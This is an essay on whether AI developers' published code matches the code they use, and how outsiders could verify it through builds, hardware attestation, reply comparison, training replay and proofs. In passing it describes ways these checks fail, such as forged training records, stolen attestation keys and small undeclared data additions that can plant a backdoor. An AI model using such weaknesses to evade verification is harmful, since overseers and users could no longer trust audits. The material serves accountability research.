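The main argument for the lenient rule is feasibility. Only IBM met even the lenient version of the criterion, so under a strict rule every company might have scored zero, and readers would have learned nothing about how the companies differ. The index team is similarly lenient elsewhere, for example by giving a company the point for inference speed even if it tests on hardware that it doesn't use in its own service.

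Critics could reply that giving every company a zero would be accurate if none publishes its real code. The team also made several other criteria stricter in 2025 to ensure that disclosures "provide useful information", according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Representative code is useful for training a similar model, but much less useful for finding out how the company trained the existing one.

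Security is another reason to accept differences between released and internal code, but it justifies leaving out particular files and rarely rewriting the whole program. Internal code can contain passwords, network addresses and the exact rules of filters that attackers want to get around. A company could remove those parts, mark the gaps and publish the rest unchanged. Wan and colleagues make a related point about the measures companies take to protect their weights from theft, which they think companies can describe with little or no harm to security. Eight of the 13 companies did so. This is only weak support for publishing code, since a general description helps attackers much less than code does.

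Defenders of the rule can also point out that rewritten code is often easier to read. The architecture is easier to understand from OpenAI's plainest version of gpt-oss than from a version optimized for speed, so the rewrite is better for students. But investigators may find the untidy original more valuable, because it contains the workarounds and mistakes that shaped the model. A company with enough staff could publish both.

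The case for a strict rule is that only the internal code is evidence about the actual model. A journalist can't tell from code written for publication whether a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking. Under the lenient rule, the company can also leave out an embarrassing grader and still get the point.

A strict rule might favour companies that are willing to lie, because outsiders can't check whether released code matches internal code. This is a serious objection as long as nobody can replay the training of a large commercial model, as volunteers can with Gensyn's small one. But a strict rule would also make lying riskier. If a company falsely stated that its release was the exact code that trained a particular model, except for two listed files, an employee, an auditor or a court could prove the statement false, whereas a claim that the code is "representative" would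 be hard to disprove.

On balance, the lenient rule suits the index team's question, since outsiders can train and run a model with a good rewrite of the code at least as easily as with the original. But the rule doesn't justify treating the point as evidence about the model that customers use. The Open Source AI Definition is worded more strictly and requires the code that the developer used.

The index team could keep its rule and also ask developers to state which aspects of their code match and list the known differences. This might take a page for a company that already publishes representative code. IBM already does something similar for its data. It reports that it processes most of its training data with its public Data Prep Kit and uses in-house tools to check licences and blocked web addresses. IBM could add a sentence saying whether the public code in open-lm-engine is the code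 that trained Granite.

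## How outsiders could check that released code is the code in use

A developer that says its published code matches its internal code may mean the code that serves the model now or the code that trained it. Outsiders need different evidence for each claim. The serving code is running today, so the server's hardware can report which software it has loaded, and anyone with an account can collect the model's replies. Training ended weeks or months ago, so checking the training code depends on records the developer kept at the time. For example, Anthropic could prove exactly which program serves Claude to users without revealing anything about the graders used to train it.

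### From source code to a running server

Servers run compiled files, so an outsider first has to link the published source code to a compiled file. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Compilers often prevent this by writing the date or a folder name into the file, so developers have to remove such details and publish the exact version of every tool. An outsider can then compile the source and check that the resulting file has the same hash as the developer's.

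The volunteers behind Debian, a version of Linux, have made most of their packages reproducible, which means that anyone can rebuild them from source and get identical files. This check assumes that the source is complete and the compiler has not been tampered with. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that could add a backdoor to other programs without leaving a trace in any source code. A successful rebuild shows that a file came from the released source, but a server could still be running a different file.

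Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software a machine has loaded, can link the file to the server:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip.
2. As the server starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip combines each hash h with its existing record m, using a hash function H: m_new = H(m_old, h).
3. An outsider sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the record together with this number. The server therefore can't reuse an old answer.
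4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the record with the value that the published software should produce.

A company could still prepare a special version for one customer and attest to it truthfully. A public log of software versions makes this hard to hide. The log combines the hashes of all versions in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash is left. The company can add versions, but it can't alter an old entry without changing that final hash. Proving that a version is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million. Outsiders also have to compare the final hashes they receive, or the company could show different logs to different people.

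Apple combined attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple described the design in June 2024. The company adds a hash of every production version of the server software to the log and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. Before sending a request, the phone gets attestations from the servers and checks that their software is in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. The phone repeats the check for every request, which is a big advantage over an annual audit.

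Apple has published source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers can't rebuild the whole system from source. They can inspect the rest as compiled files and run them on a Mac. The scheme is good evidence that the servers run the listed software, but weaker evidence of what all of that software does. Apple designed it to show that nobody, including its own staff, can read or keep users' requests. Google announced a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025, so the approach is practical for large models.

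An attestation covers only what the chip has measured. If a server loads its weights or system prompt from a database after starting, either could change without changing the attestation. A company that wanted to prove more would have to include hashes of the weights, the chat template and the sampling settings in the attestation.

Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, the paper TEE.fail showed that attaching a device to the memory of Intel and AMD systems, with less than $1,000 of equipment, was enough to extract their attestation keys. Attestation usually reassures a customer who doesn't trust a cloud company's software or remote staff. Here, the outsider is checking the company that owns the servers and can open them at any time. Apple tries to reduce this risk by inspecting its hardware before use, with an outside observer monitoring part of the process.

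Most model names identify a system much less precisely than an entry in Apple's log does. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that customers may get different models under the name "Model 4.5" today and tomorrow. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants developers to include a hash of each deployed version in its name and run published safety tests inside attested hardware that records complete transcripts. Developers would also deposit an identical copy of the model with a third party and release it later, for example once public models had overtaken it on every risk that developers track. This would suit closed-weight developers, but outsiders might wait years for the release that allows the final check.

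### What replies can reveal

Outsiders can also test a service without seeing its servers, by comparing its replies with those from a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They send the same prompts to both, collect several replies to each, and calculate

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the service, E is an average, and k measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions where they agree. If the service behaves like the copy, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

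Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. They tried it on a range of changes, including compressed weights and further training. With about ten replies per prompt, the test detected the median type of change 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show whether the code, the weights or a setting caused the difference.

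Repeating the test catches more changes but also raises the risk of a false alarm. With three independent attempts, at least one would detect the median change 98.8% of the time (1 − 0.226³), but at least one would wrongly flag an honest service 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Changes that affect few requests are much harder to find. If a service gives altered replies to a fraction q of requests, MMD² shrinks by a factor of q², so a tester needs roughly 1/q² times as many replies. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, so detecting it would take about 15,600 times as many replies as detecting a fault that affected every request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting compressed models and providers that substitute another model only some of the time.

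Newer methods need far less text because the provider reveals the random seed used for sampling. A checker with the same weights can then predict nearly every token, and the remaining differences come mostly from rounding when two tokens are almost tied. With 300 tokens of output, *DiFR* (2025) uses this idea to detect weights compressed to four bits each. It rates a random sample from the compressed weights as more suspicious than a random sample from the original weights over 99.9% of the time.

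*TOPLOC* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a method in which the provider sends a 258-byte fingerprint of the network's internal values for every 32 tokens. The checker recomputes these values and compares them with the fingerprint. The method made no errors in the company's tests of altered models, prompts and numerical precision. A dishonest provider could still write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the text through the proper one to make the fingerprints. A careful checker would therefore also test whether the proper model was likely to have chosen those tokens.

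All of these methods compare replies, not code, so a complete rewrite of the serving code would pass if it gave the same replies. They also need a set of replies to compare against. An outsider without Claude's weights can check whether Claude has changed since last month, or whether it behaves differently on Amazon's servers, but can't run Anthropic's published code to produce the expected replies. An auditor with confidential access to the weights could.

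Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that access. A developer would commit to a hidden set of weights, then prove mathematically that those weights and a stated program produced a particular reply. *zkLLM* (2024) reports such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes but took up to 15 minutes to generate, so a service could prove only occasional replies this way.

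### Evidence that certain code trained a model

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep a record of training for others to check. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, reruns the next stretch of training, and accepts it if

distance(w_rerun, w_saved) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that allows for rounding differences. To save money, the verifier reruns only some stretches, chiefly those in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers.

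The tolerance also lets someone who has only the finished weights invent a training history, with checkpoints so close together that every step falls within δ. They can also construct artificial data that pushes the weights from one fake checkpoint to the next. Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) produced false records that passed verification, using much less computation than honest training. Fang's group, which included some of the method's inventors, concluded that a provably secure version would need advances in the theory of optimisation.

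Proof-of-learning was meant for ownership disputes, where a thief has the weights but not the training history. A developer that wants to hide one dataset has a much easier job, because it can start from a real history and change only part of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud dealt with this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their proof-of-training-data protocol adds three checks to the reruns:

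- The developer commits to hashes of the checkpoints and data, so it can't rewrite the record later.
- Random numbers that the developer doesn't control determine the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes an invented history harder to construct.
- The verifier tests each checkpoint on the data it has supposedly just seen. Networks briefly remember recent text and predict it better than similar text they haven't seen. If this advantage is missing, the developer probably trained on something else.

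The combination caught the attacks known at the time in experiments with small language models such as GPT-2. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still add a small amount of undeclared data without being detected, and that can be enough to create a backdoor. Exact replay, which Gensyn demonstrated with its 1.6-billion-parameter model, would detect such additions in any step that somebody reruns, because the results must match exactly.

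Replay could also expose a missing grader. In the earlier example of a withheld engagement grader, the released code gives two correct replies the same score, so the weights should not change. If the saved checkpoint shows that they did, something is missing from the release. This check requires a record of the answers the model generated and enough information to recalculate their scores. If the verifier accepts the recorded scores instead, the replay will succeed without revealing the hidden grader.

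Keeping and checking these records would be expensive but possible for a frontier developer. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 1.3 petabytes, not counting optimizer data. Rerunning 1% of a training run that cost $1.7 billion would cost around $17 million. Zero-knowledge proofs are much further from practical use in training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a proof that took 15 minutes for one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters.

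| Method | What it can establish | Main assumptions | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | A compiled file came from the published source | Complete source, honest tools | Ordinary software, routinely |
| Attestation with a public log | A server loaded a listed version | Secure chips, and measurements that include weights and settings | Large commercial AI services |
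| Comparing replies | A service behaves like a reference copy | A trusted copy or earlier replies | Commercial services running Llama |
| Replaying training | The declared code and data produced the checkpoints | Complete records, little or no tolerance | Small models, up to Gensyn's |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation produced a result | Sound cryptography, commitment to the right model | Experiments |

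Attestation is the only method that has been used in AI services comparable in scale to the leading chatbots. No developer has publicly used the methods for checking training to verify a frontier model.

### X's recommendation code, 2023 to May 2026

The clearest public test of a promise that released code matches the code in use involves X's "For You" feed rather than a language model. X has released the feed's code several times, and its owner, Elon Musk, has promised an outside check that the published code is what runs.

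Twitter, as X was then called, made its first code release on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the release lacked the trained models and their data, which Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy. The release included code for training the ranking models, but not for training the detectors for most kinds of rule-breaking posts. Staff changed the scoring factors so often that Twitter stored them outside the code and had to publish them separately. Public code that matched the internal code exactly would therefore still have omitted these numbers, which the institute considered the most important.

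CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted but found no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. That judgement came from reading the code, without access to the servers. Some labels in the code, such as "author_is_elon" and "author_is_democrat", looked sinister, but the technologist Anil Dash thought the explanation was probably boring, according to Fortune (2023). A reader would need to see what other programs did with the labels to settle the matter.

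In January 2026, Musk promised a new release of X's algorithm code, with updates every four weeks. BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* reported in May that the code had not changed since its publication on 17 January. According to Engadget, X gave "security reasons" for withholding the scoring factors.

X updated the code on 15 May. The developer Björn Roberg tried to build it and described the result in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*. Roberg found that the files that tell the compiler how to assemble the programs were missing, along with more than sixty named settings. In one Python file, somebody had apparently deleted the first half of a condition and left the "and" that followed it, so Python could not parse the file. X's small demonstration model came with a script to run it, but the surrounding system would not build.

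Outsiders need the company's cooperation to prove that released code is the code in use, but Roberg could disprove it for that Python file without X's help, because a file with a syntax error can't be running on X's servers. X had edited the file for publication. The errors don't show that X changed how the system ranks posts, and Roberg thought a hurried, mostly automatic clean-up was a likely cause.

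### The promised review of X

On 15 July 2026, Musk wrote that X would publish its entire code "with no exceptions" after a security review. More unusually, he promised that outside reviewers would examine the running system "to confirm that the open source code is what is running" (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026). Hutchinson was sceptical because X had not kept its 2023 release up to date (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026).

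xAI published the code of a programming tool just after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files, in one case including passwords and private photos (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). xAI also disabled the feature. On 25 July, Musk repeated that the rest of X's code would follow in August, with third-party audits. The Chinese technology site IT之家 found no named auditors, no description of the audit process and no word on how X would keep the code up to date.

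The release of 13 August was by far the fullest. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that it includes the code X uses to train and serve Phoenix, its ranking model, as well as synthetic data and small configurations that outsiders can run. It also includes the working scoring factors:

| Predicted reaction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
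| Sharing by copying the link | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5). X corrected them the next day, because the factors apply to predictions, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 4% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.003% chance of a report. The post's score from these reactions is

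0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.005 − 234 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.038.

If X secretly doubled the scores of one author's posts, the same post would score 0.076. A user might see it higher in the feed but could not detect the doubling, because the user doesn't know Phoenix's predictions for it or for the posts competing with it.

Statistics on views have the same problem. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from mid-July 2024, when he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Some commenters on Slashdot took this as evidence of a secret boost, while others replied that the endorsement was big news and would have drawn readers anyway. Outsiders can't easily distinguish between these explanations without access to the internal system.

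Users can test a few strict rules themselves, though most rules are harder to check. Antipov reports that the published code removes posts older than 48 hours before it ranks the rest. If people regularly found week-old recommendations in their feeds, the code or the setting in use would differ from the published version, unless another part of the system had added those posts.

The release contained only part of X's code. An anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists the live Phoenix weights, the prompts for a content-checking system called Grox, the advertising auction and some rule files among the omissions. It also reports that several safety thresholds were replaced with 9.99. If the guide is right, the public files must differ from the ones in use, and a reviewer could at most confirm that they match apart from a list of known differences. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had updated the ranking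 code again by 10 September, but none of the nine public repositories on its page contained the rest of the social network's code.

There is no public sign that the promised review has taken place. X has not named a reviewer, and nobody has published results. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that unnamed researchers saw the code before the August release, but reading code in advance doesn't show what the servers run. Tang, who was invited to help with the release, warned that publishing the live weights could enable fraud and would not establish which system X had released. Tang's account doesn't describe any check of the running system.

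A proper review would need at least the following:

- **A complete build.** Reviewers should compile the public code themselves, compare it with the programs on servers they choose, and get an explanation for every difference.
- **Live settings.** Antipov notes that some settings of the boost for new authors depend on which experiment a user is in. Two people can therefore get different treatment from the same code, so reviewers would need the settings for each experimental group and a history of changes.
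- **The model in use.** Reviewers would need the Phoenix weights, or at least a way to run them privately, plus hashes showing which version served which requests.
- **Real requests.** With users' consent, reviewers could take a sample of feeds, recompute them from the recorded inputs, and compare the results with what X actually showed. This would catch a program that altered the order after the published code had finished.
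- **Manual actions.** The code contains a label called FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, which keeps a post out of the home feed. The code explains what happens to a labelled post, while X's internal records would show who applied the label and why.

The findings from a single visit would soon be out of date. X's factor for a reply was 13.5 in the 2023 release and 5 in August 2026, and X can change it again at any time. Reviewers would need to return unannounced or receive continuous evidence from the servers.

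VeritasActa's *x-algorithm-receipts* shows what such evidence could look like. For each run of X's demonstration model, it produces a signed receipt with hashes of the code, model, settings, inputs and results. According to its documentation, it doesn't audit the real service. If X issued receipts from ordinary servers, users would still have to trust X to hash the right files. Receipts from attested hardware would be much more convincing.

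According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media*, the cryptocurrency developer proposed that social networks prove every ranking decision with zero-knowledge proofs and publish their full code one or two years later. X builds a new feed for every request, so it would have to produce an enormous number of proofs. Reviewers could instead check a random sample, which would take far less computation, provided that X could not predict which feeds they would pick.

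## Whether publishing code makes a developer transparent

Transparency is easiest to judge by whether a developer's disclosures let a particular audience answer a particular question that it could not answer before. Publishing code can make a company transparent to a research group that wants to copy its training method, but not to a parent who wants to know how its chatbot talks to children.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open models, started from a similar idea in its 2023 critique of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It called transparency "a mechanism for achieving other ethical values, such as accountability", and complained that the index mostly scored disclosures without regard to their purpose. The index team accepts that transparency is a means to other ends. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of the paper on the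 index's first edition, warns policymakers that transparency is "only useful insofar as the information it yields is actionable".

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses a lot about its practices. Meta scored 31 for transparency in 2025 although anyone can download its flagship model, while Writer, which sells AI to businesses and keeps its flagship's weights closed, scored 72. A company can publish code without releasing weights or disclosing much about its practices, so the value of the code depends on which questions outsiders can answer with it.

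### What different people want to know

The table below generously assumes that a closed-weight developer publishes all its code and configuration, and that both match what it uses internally.

| Who is asking | Question | Inference code | Training code | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Which stage of training produced an ability? | No | Partly, through experiments on small models | Checkpoints |
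| Researchers | Were benchmark answers in the training data? | No | Only how the developer tried to remove them | The data, or a measurement of the overlap |
| Auditors | Did training reward flattery? | No | Yes, if the graders are readable rules | Samples of graded answers |
| Auditors | Did the developer run its safety tests as described? | No | No | Test code, prompts and logs |
| Regulators | Could the model help someone make a weapon? | No | No | Tests of the model itself |
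| Regulators | What harm has the model done since its release? | No | No | Incident reports |
| Business customers | Will the model change without notice? | No | No | A versioning policy |
| Business customers | Does the service keep our messages? | Partly, if it includes the storage software | No | A retention policy and an audit |
| The public | Did the company train on my writing? | No | Sometimes, if the configuration names the sources | A way to search the data |
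| The public | Why did the chatbot refuse my request? | Sometimes, if a written rule caused it | Possible causes only | An explanation from the company |

Code is most useful to people who study methods. No one can answer four of the ten questions from code, because they concern tests of the finished model, the company's plans or events after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study of such information by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, in which Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess how well 13 developers share usage information, support research on social effects and report incidents. Usage figures and incident reports come from a company's records, so even a complete code release would not contain them.

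Some of the missing documents would take little work to produce. Wan and colleagues name six companies that have not published a versioning protocol, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. A business that wants to know whether its software will still work next month would learn more from a one-page protocol than from all of the training code. Other gaps are harder to fill. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluations.

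### The argument for publishing code

The case for treating a code release as meaningful transparency has four premises:

1. Code records how the developer made the model.
2. Competent outsiders can read the code.
3. What they read is true of the model that people use.
4. They can act on what they find.

If all four premises hold, outsiders can find out how a company made its model and act on what they learn. The best-known objections come from law and social science and predate today's chatbots. They apply to some of the premises much more than to others.

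### Whether code records how a model was made

Code records a training method well, but it is a poor record of many of the decisions around it. A company could train ten models with the same code but different random seeds, then release the one that test users chatted with longest. Engagement would determine which model the public got, even though no grader in the code rewarded it. If the models' engagement scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who read all the training code would not know that the company chose the model by engagement.

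*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated process is fair. In the US immigrant visa lottery, for example, an official could run a fair program repeatedly until a friend won, and the published code would look the same as if the official had run it once. The article proposes that the agency commit to the program and its secret inputs before the draw, and mix in a random number that the agency can't control. Anyone could then check that the announced winners came from the one permitted run.

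"Accountable Algorithms" argues that disclosure is unnecessary because cryptography can show that an organisation followed a rule without revealing the rule. A tax office, for example, would help people evade tax if it published exactly how it picks returns to audit. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show that it had applied the same secret rule to everyone.

The first half of the argument is even stronger for AI models than for lotteries, because most of a model's behaviour is in weights that the code doesn't contain. The second half is weaker, at least for now, because zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow for training a large model. They also wouldn't necessarily show what the developer rewarded, which is what many people want to know. A company could prove that it had applied the same grader to every reply without the public learning that the grader rewarded engagement. The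 code and its settings are hard to replace as a source of that information.

### Whether outsiders can read it

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three causes of opacity. Companies keep algorithms secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning produces large sets of numbers that don't correspond to human reasons. Burrell illustrates the third with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for loops and straight lines, but the patterns the network learned in its middle layer don't resemble anything a person would name.

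Publishing code removes only one barrier to transparency, secrecy, and removes it only for the code. In 2016, the shortage of skilled readers was a powerful objection, since a release of a million lines was useful mainly to people who already worked on similar systems. That objection is much weaker now because AI agents can search a large codebase, trace how a setting reaches a grader and explain the result in plain language. They can also notice when a program refers to a file missing from the release, which gives readers some protection against careless omissions.

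The remaining difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a release has 10,000 functions, five of which affect the model's behaviour in ways the developer hasn't mentioned. An agent that flags 80% of those five and 1% of the rest would list about 104 functions, of which four matter. A small team could check that list in a few days, whereas almost nobody would read all 10,000 functions. The agent would therefore make the audit possible, but the team would still have to recognise which four matter.

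Wan and colleagues found a similar division of labour when they asked an agent built on Claude 4, a model from 2025, to find public information about six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent did better than the human team on 13 of the 100 indicators per company and worse on eight. It did worst on indicators about how companies build their models, possibly because the answers required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings. The task involved documents rather than code, and current agents are much better at close reading, so the result probably understates what they could do with a code release.

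An agent can report that a program penalises long answers, but judging whether that is a problem requires knowing what the developer was trying to achieve and who uses the model. Auditors would also be wise not to rely on a company's own model to examine that company's code. Skill at reading code doesn't help with the learned numbers in Burrell's example, because a closed-weight developer doesn't publish them.

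### Whether what they read is true of the model

The premise that publishing code makes a developer transparent is the weakest one for a closed-weight developer. A developer can get credit on the transparency index for code that doesn't match its internal code, and outsiders have no established way to check the training code of a frontier model. Readers therefore have to consider what the company would have published if it had something to hide.

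Take an outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that a company rewards its chatbot for keeping people talking. The company publishes its graders, and none of them rewards engagement. If the company doesn't use such a grader, this is what the release would look like anyway. If it does use one, let r be the probability that it would leave the grader out. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company rewards engagement is now

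0.3r / (0.3r + 0.7).

| Chance that a company with such a grader would leave it out (r) | Outsider's estimate after reading the code |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% |

In the first row, the outsider learns nothing about engagement from the release, however much code it contains. In the last row, the same files are strong evidence, because the company would probably not have dared to remove the grader. Audits, whistleblowers and penalties for false statements can reduce r, making published code more informative even when nobody has caught a company cheating.

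The example also shows how partial disclosure differs from misleading disclosure. A partial disclosure leaves some questions open and the reader knows which ones, while a misleading disclosure makes the reader more confident in a wrong answer. If the company removes the engagement grader and writes "we have left out one grader", the release is partial. If it instead calls the release complete, a trusting reader will conclude that there is no such grader, and would have been better off with no release.

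*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) defines transparency as "openness in good faith". Good faith matters because a company that wants to inform its readers will usually say what it left out. But honest developers can also mislead, as DeepSeek probably did with its faulty demo code for V3.2-Exp. A sensible test is whether the release would lead a careful reader to a false conclusion, whatever the developer intended.

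Most disclosure by AI companies is partial and selective. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies sometimes disclosed only the least demanding items on a topic. Of 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only five had published evaluations of unintentional harm and four of intentional harm. Describing risks in this way misleads readers only if they take the description as evidence that the company has measured them. A code release has the same weakness if it includes the network and the optimizer, which are fairly uncontroversial, but leaves out the graders.

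*Seeing without Knowing*, a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, adds that an organisation can hide important information by disclosing so much else that it gets lost. AI agents make this tactic less effective with code. They help less with another of the article's ten limits on transparency, that systems change over time.

### Whether anyone can act on what they find

Ananny and Crawford's most serious objection is that people who can see a problem but lack the power to get it fixed may become cynical. Ananny and Crawford also doubt that looking inside a system is enough to understand it, since its effects depend on the people and institutions around it. They recommend studying the system together with those people and institutions, which for a chatbot would include the workers who rate its answers, the managers who choose which version to release and the businesses that build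 products on it.

The engineer who traced Kimi K2's failed tool calls could act on the findings, because vLLM was open to changes and Moonshot AI was willing to correct its template. Someone who found a harmful grader in a closed developer's training code could publish the finding, complain to the company or stop using the product, but they couldn't retrain the model. Whether the company acted would depend on its customers, its regulators and the press.

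Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when customers are able to demand it. Bommasani and colleagues report that some companies took part in the index because their customers had asked about transparency. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for detailed information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. With only 13 companies, other explanations are possible, and Amazon scored 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

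Disclosure also doesn't make a practice acceptable. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour. It would earn the index's point for wage disclosure, while a company that paid $20 an hour but didn't disclose it would not. The disclosure would still be valuable because journalists, unions and regulators could use it against the company. Publishing a grader that rewards engagement would likewise count as transparency about a bad practice, and its value would depend on how people responded.

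### EleutherAI's critique of the index

These questions had already come up in the debate over the first edition of the index, published in October 2023. Stanford CRFM (2023) reported that ten developers scored an average of 37 out of 100, with a top score of 54. EleutherAI responded that month with a critique by Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron, who argued that the index mainly measured how well companies documented a commercial product.

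EleutherAI's main example was BLOOMZ, a model from the research collaboration BigScience. It scored 53 on the index, and EleutherAI thought it deserved 85. Some of the difference came from alleged mistakes, such as marking BLOOMZ down for not stating who owned the computers, although the model's paper did. Other points were lost on questions that suit a company with customers, such as how users can appeal against a ban. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it made the model. EleutherAI thought GPT-4 would have scored zero on an index designed for researchers.

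The best-known figure in the critique is that weights and data were worth only three of the 100 points. The index team had told EleutherAI that releasing weights helped a developer satisfy six indicators, but EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had satisfied five of them. That left one point that only a developer with public weights could earn, plus two for access to data. EleutherAI corrected an earlier version of the critique that had left out the point for weights.

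EleutherAI concluded more broadly that companies with enough staff could write a document for each indicator and earn points "on paper without making real change", while small research groups did not have the staff to do so. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, highlighted the related worry that scores turn transparency into a goal in itself. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's score rose by one point in the following edition, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text and so could not detect text from GPT-4. The disclosure was honest and useful, but OpenAI earned the point without changing its practices.

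The count of three points is fair, but the accusation of bias against open models is harder to assess. Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues conceded in *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), a post announcing the index, that many indicators were easier for closed models to satisfy. Open models still took the top two places, which EleutherAI thought only showed how large the real gap was. Both sides also had ties to the disputed model, BLOOMZ. The critics disclosed that they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had, and two members of the index team had contributed to BigScience.

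### How the index changed

The index team does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but it accepts several of the general criticisms in its journal paper. It acknowledges that it usually rounded half-points up, and that companies could game the index by adding minor details on easy indicators. The team also revised the index in later editions. For 2025, it wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept nine unchanged. It doesn't present these changes as a response to EleutherAI, but many of them are relevant to the critique.

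| EleutherAI's complaint | Later change | Does it meet the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| The team overlooked published information | Since 2024, companies can submit their own reports | Largely, though the team still had to search for six of the 13 companies in 2025 |
| Companies earn points with vague statements | Companies must list the abilities they specifically trained for; "text generation" no longer counts | Partly, since most points still reward documents |
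| The index undervalues material that others can reproduce | A reproducible evaluation now requires published code and prompts, and there is a new point for training and inference code | Partly |
| Developers who rent computers may not know their energy use | They can earn the point by naming the company that has the figures | Yes |
| The index judges research projects as if they were products | It now covers only companies | Yes, by leaving such projects out |
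| Weights and data are worth three points | Open weights, outside access to data and replicable data are worth one point each | No |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the rules were stricter. The team also scored different companies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The new code indicator improves on the 2023 list, which covered whether developers disclosed their software frameworks but not whether they released their code.

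The weighting has hardly changed. Weights and data still account for three points, and code adds a fourth. Two of the four don't require a public release, because a developer can earn them by giving an outside auditor access to the data and describing it well enough for others to rebuild it. A company could score 98, three points more than IBM's record, without publishing its weights or the code that trains and runs its model, if it met every other criterion.

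## What definitions and laws now ask for in code

Two voluntary definitions of open AI require developers to publish training and inference code. Laws on frontier AI mostly require documents, and none in the EU, California, New York or Illinois makes a developer publish its code. But European regulators can demand to see code in private, and since August 2026 they have been able to fine developers who refuse.

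### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, an AI system must be available for anyone to use, study, modify and share without asking permission. The developer must also provide the "preferred form" for modifying the system, which consists of the weights, detailed information about the training data, and code.

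The code must be "the complete source code used to train and run the system". It includes, where the developer used them:

- programs for processing and filtering data
- training code, with its "arguments and settings"
- code for validation and testing
- supporting libraries, such as the tokenizer and programs that search for good settings
- inference code and the architecture

All of it needs a licence that the initiative has approved, such as Apache 2.0, so a developer can't forbid commercial use.

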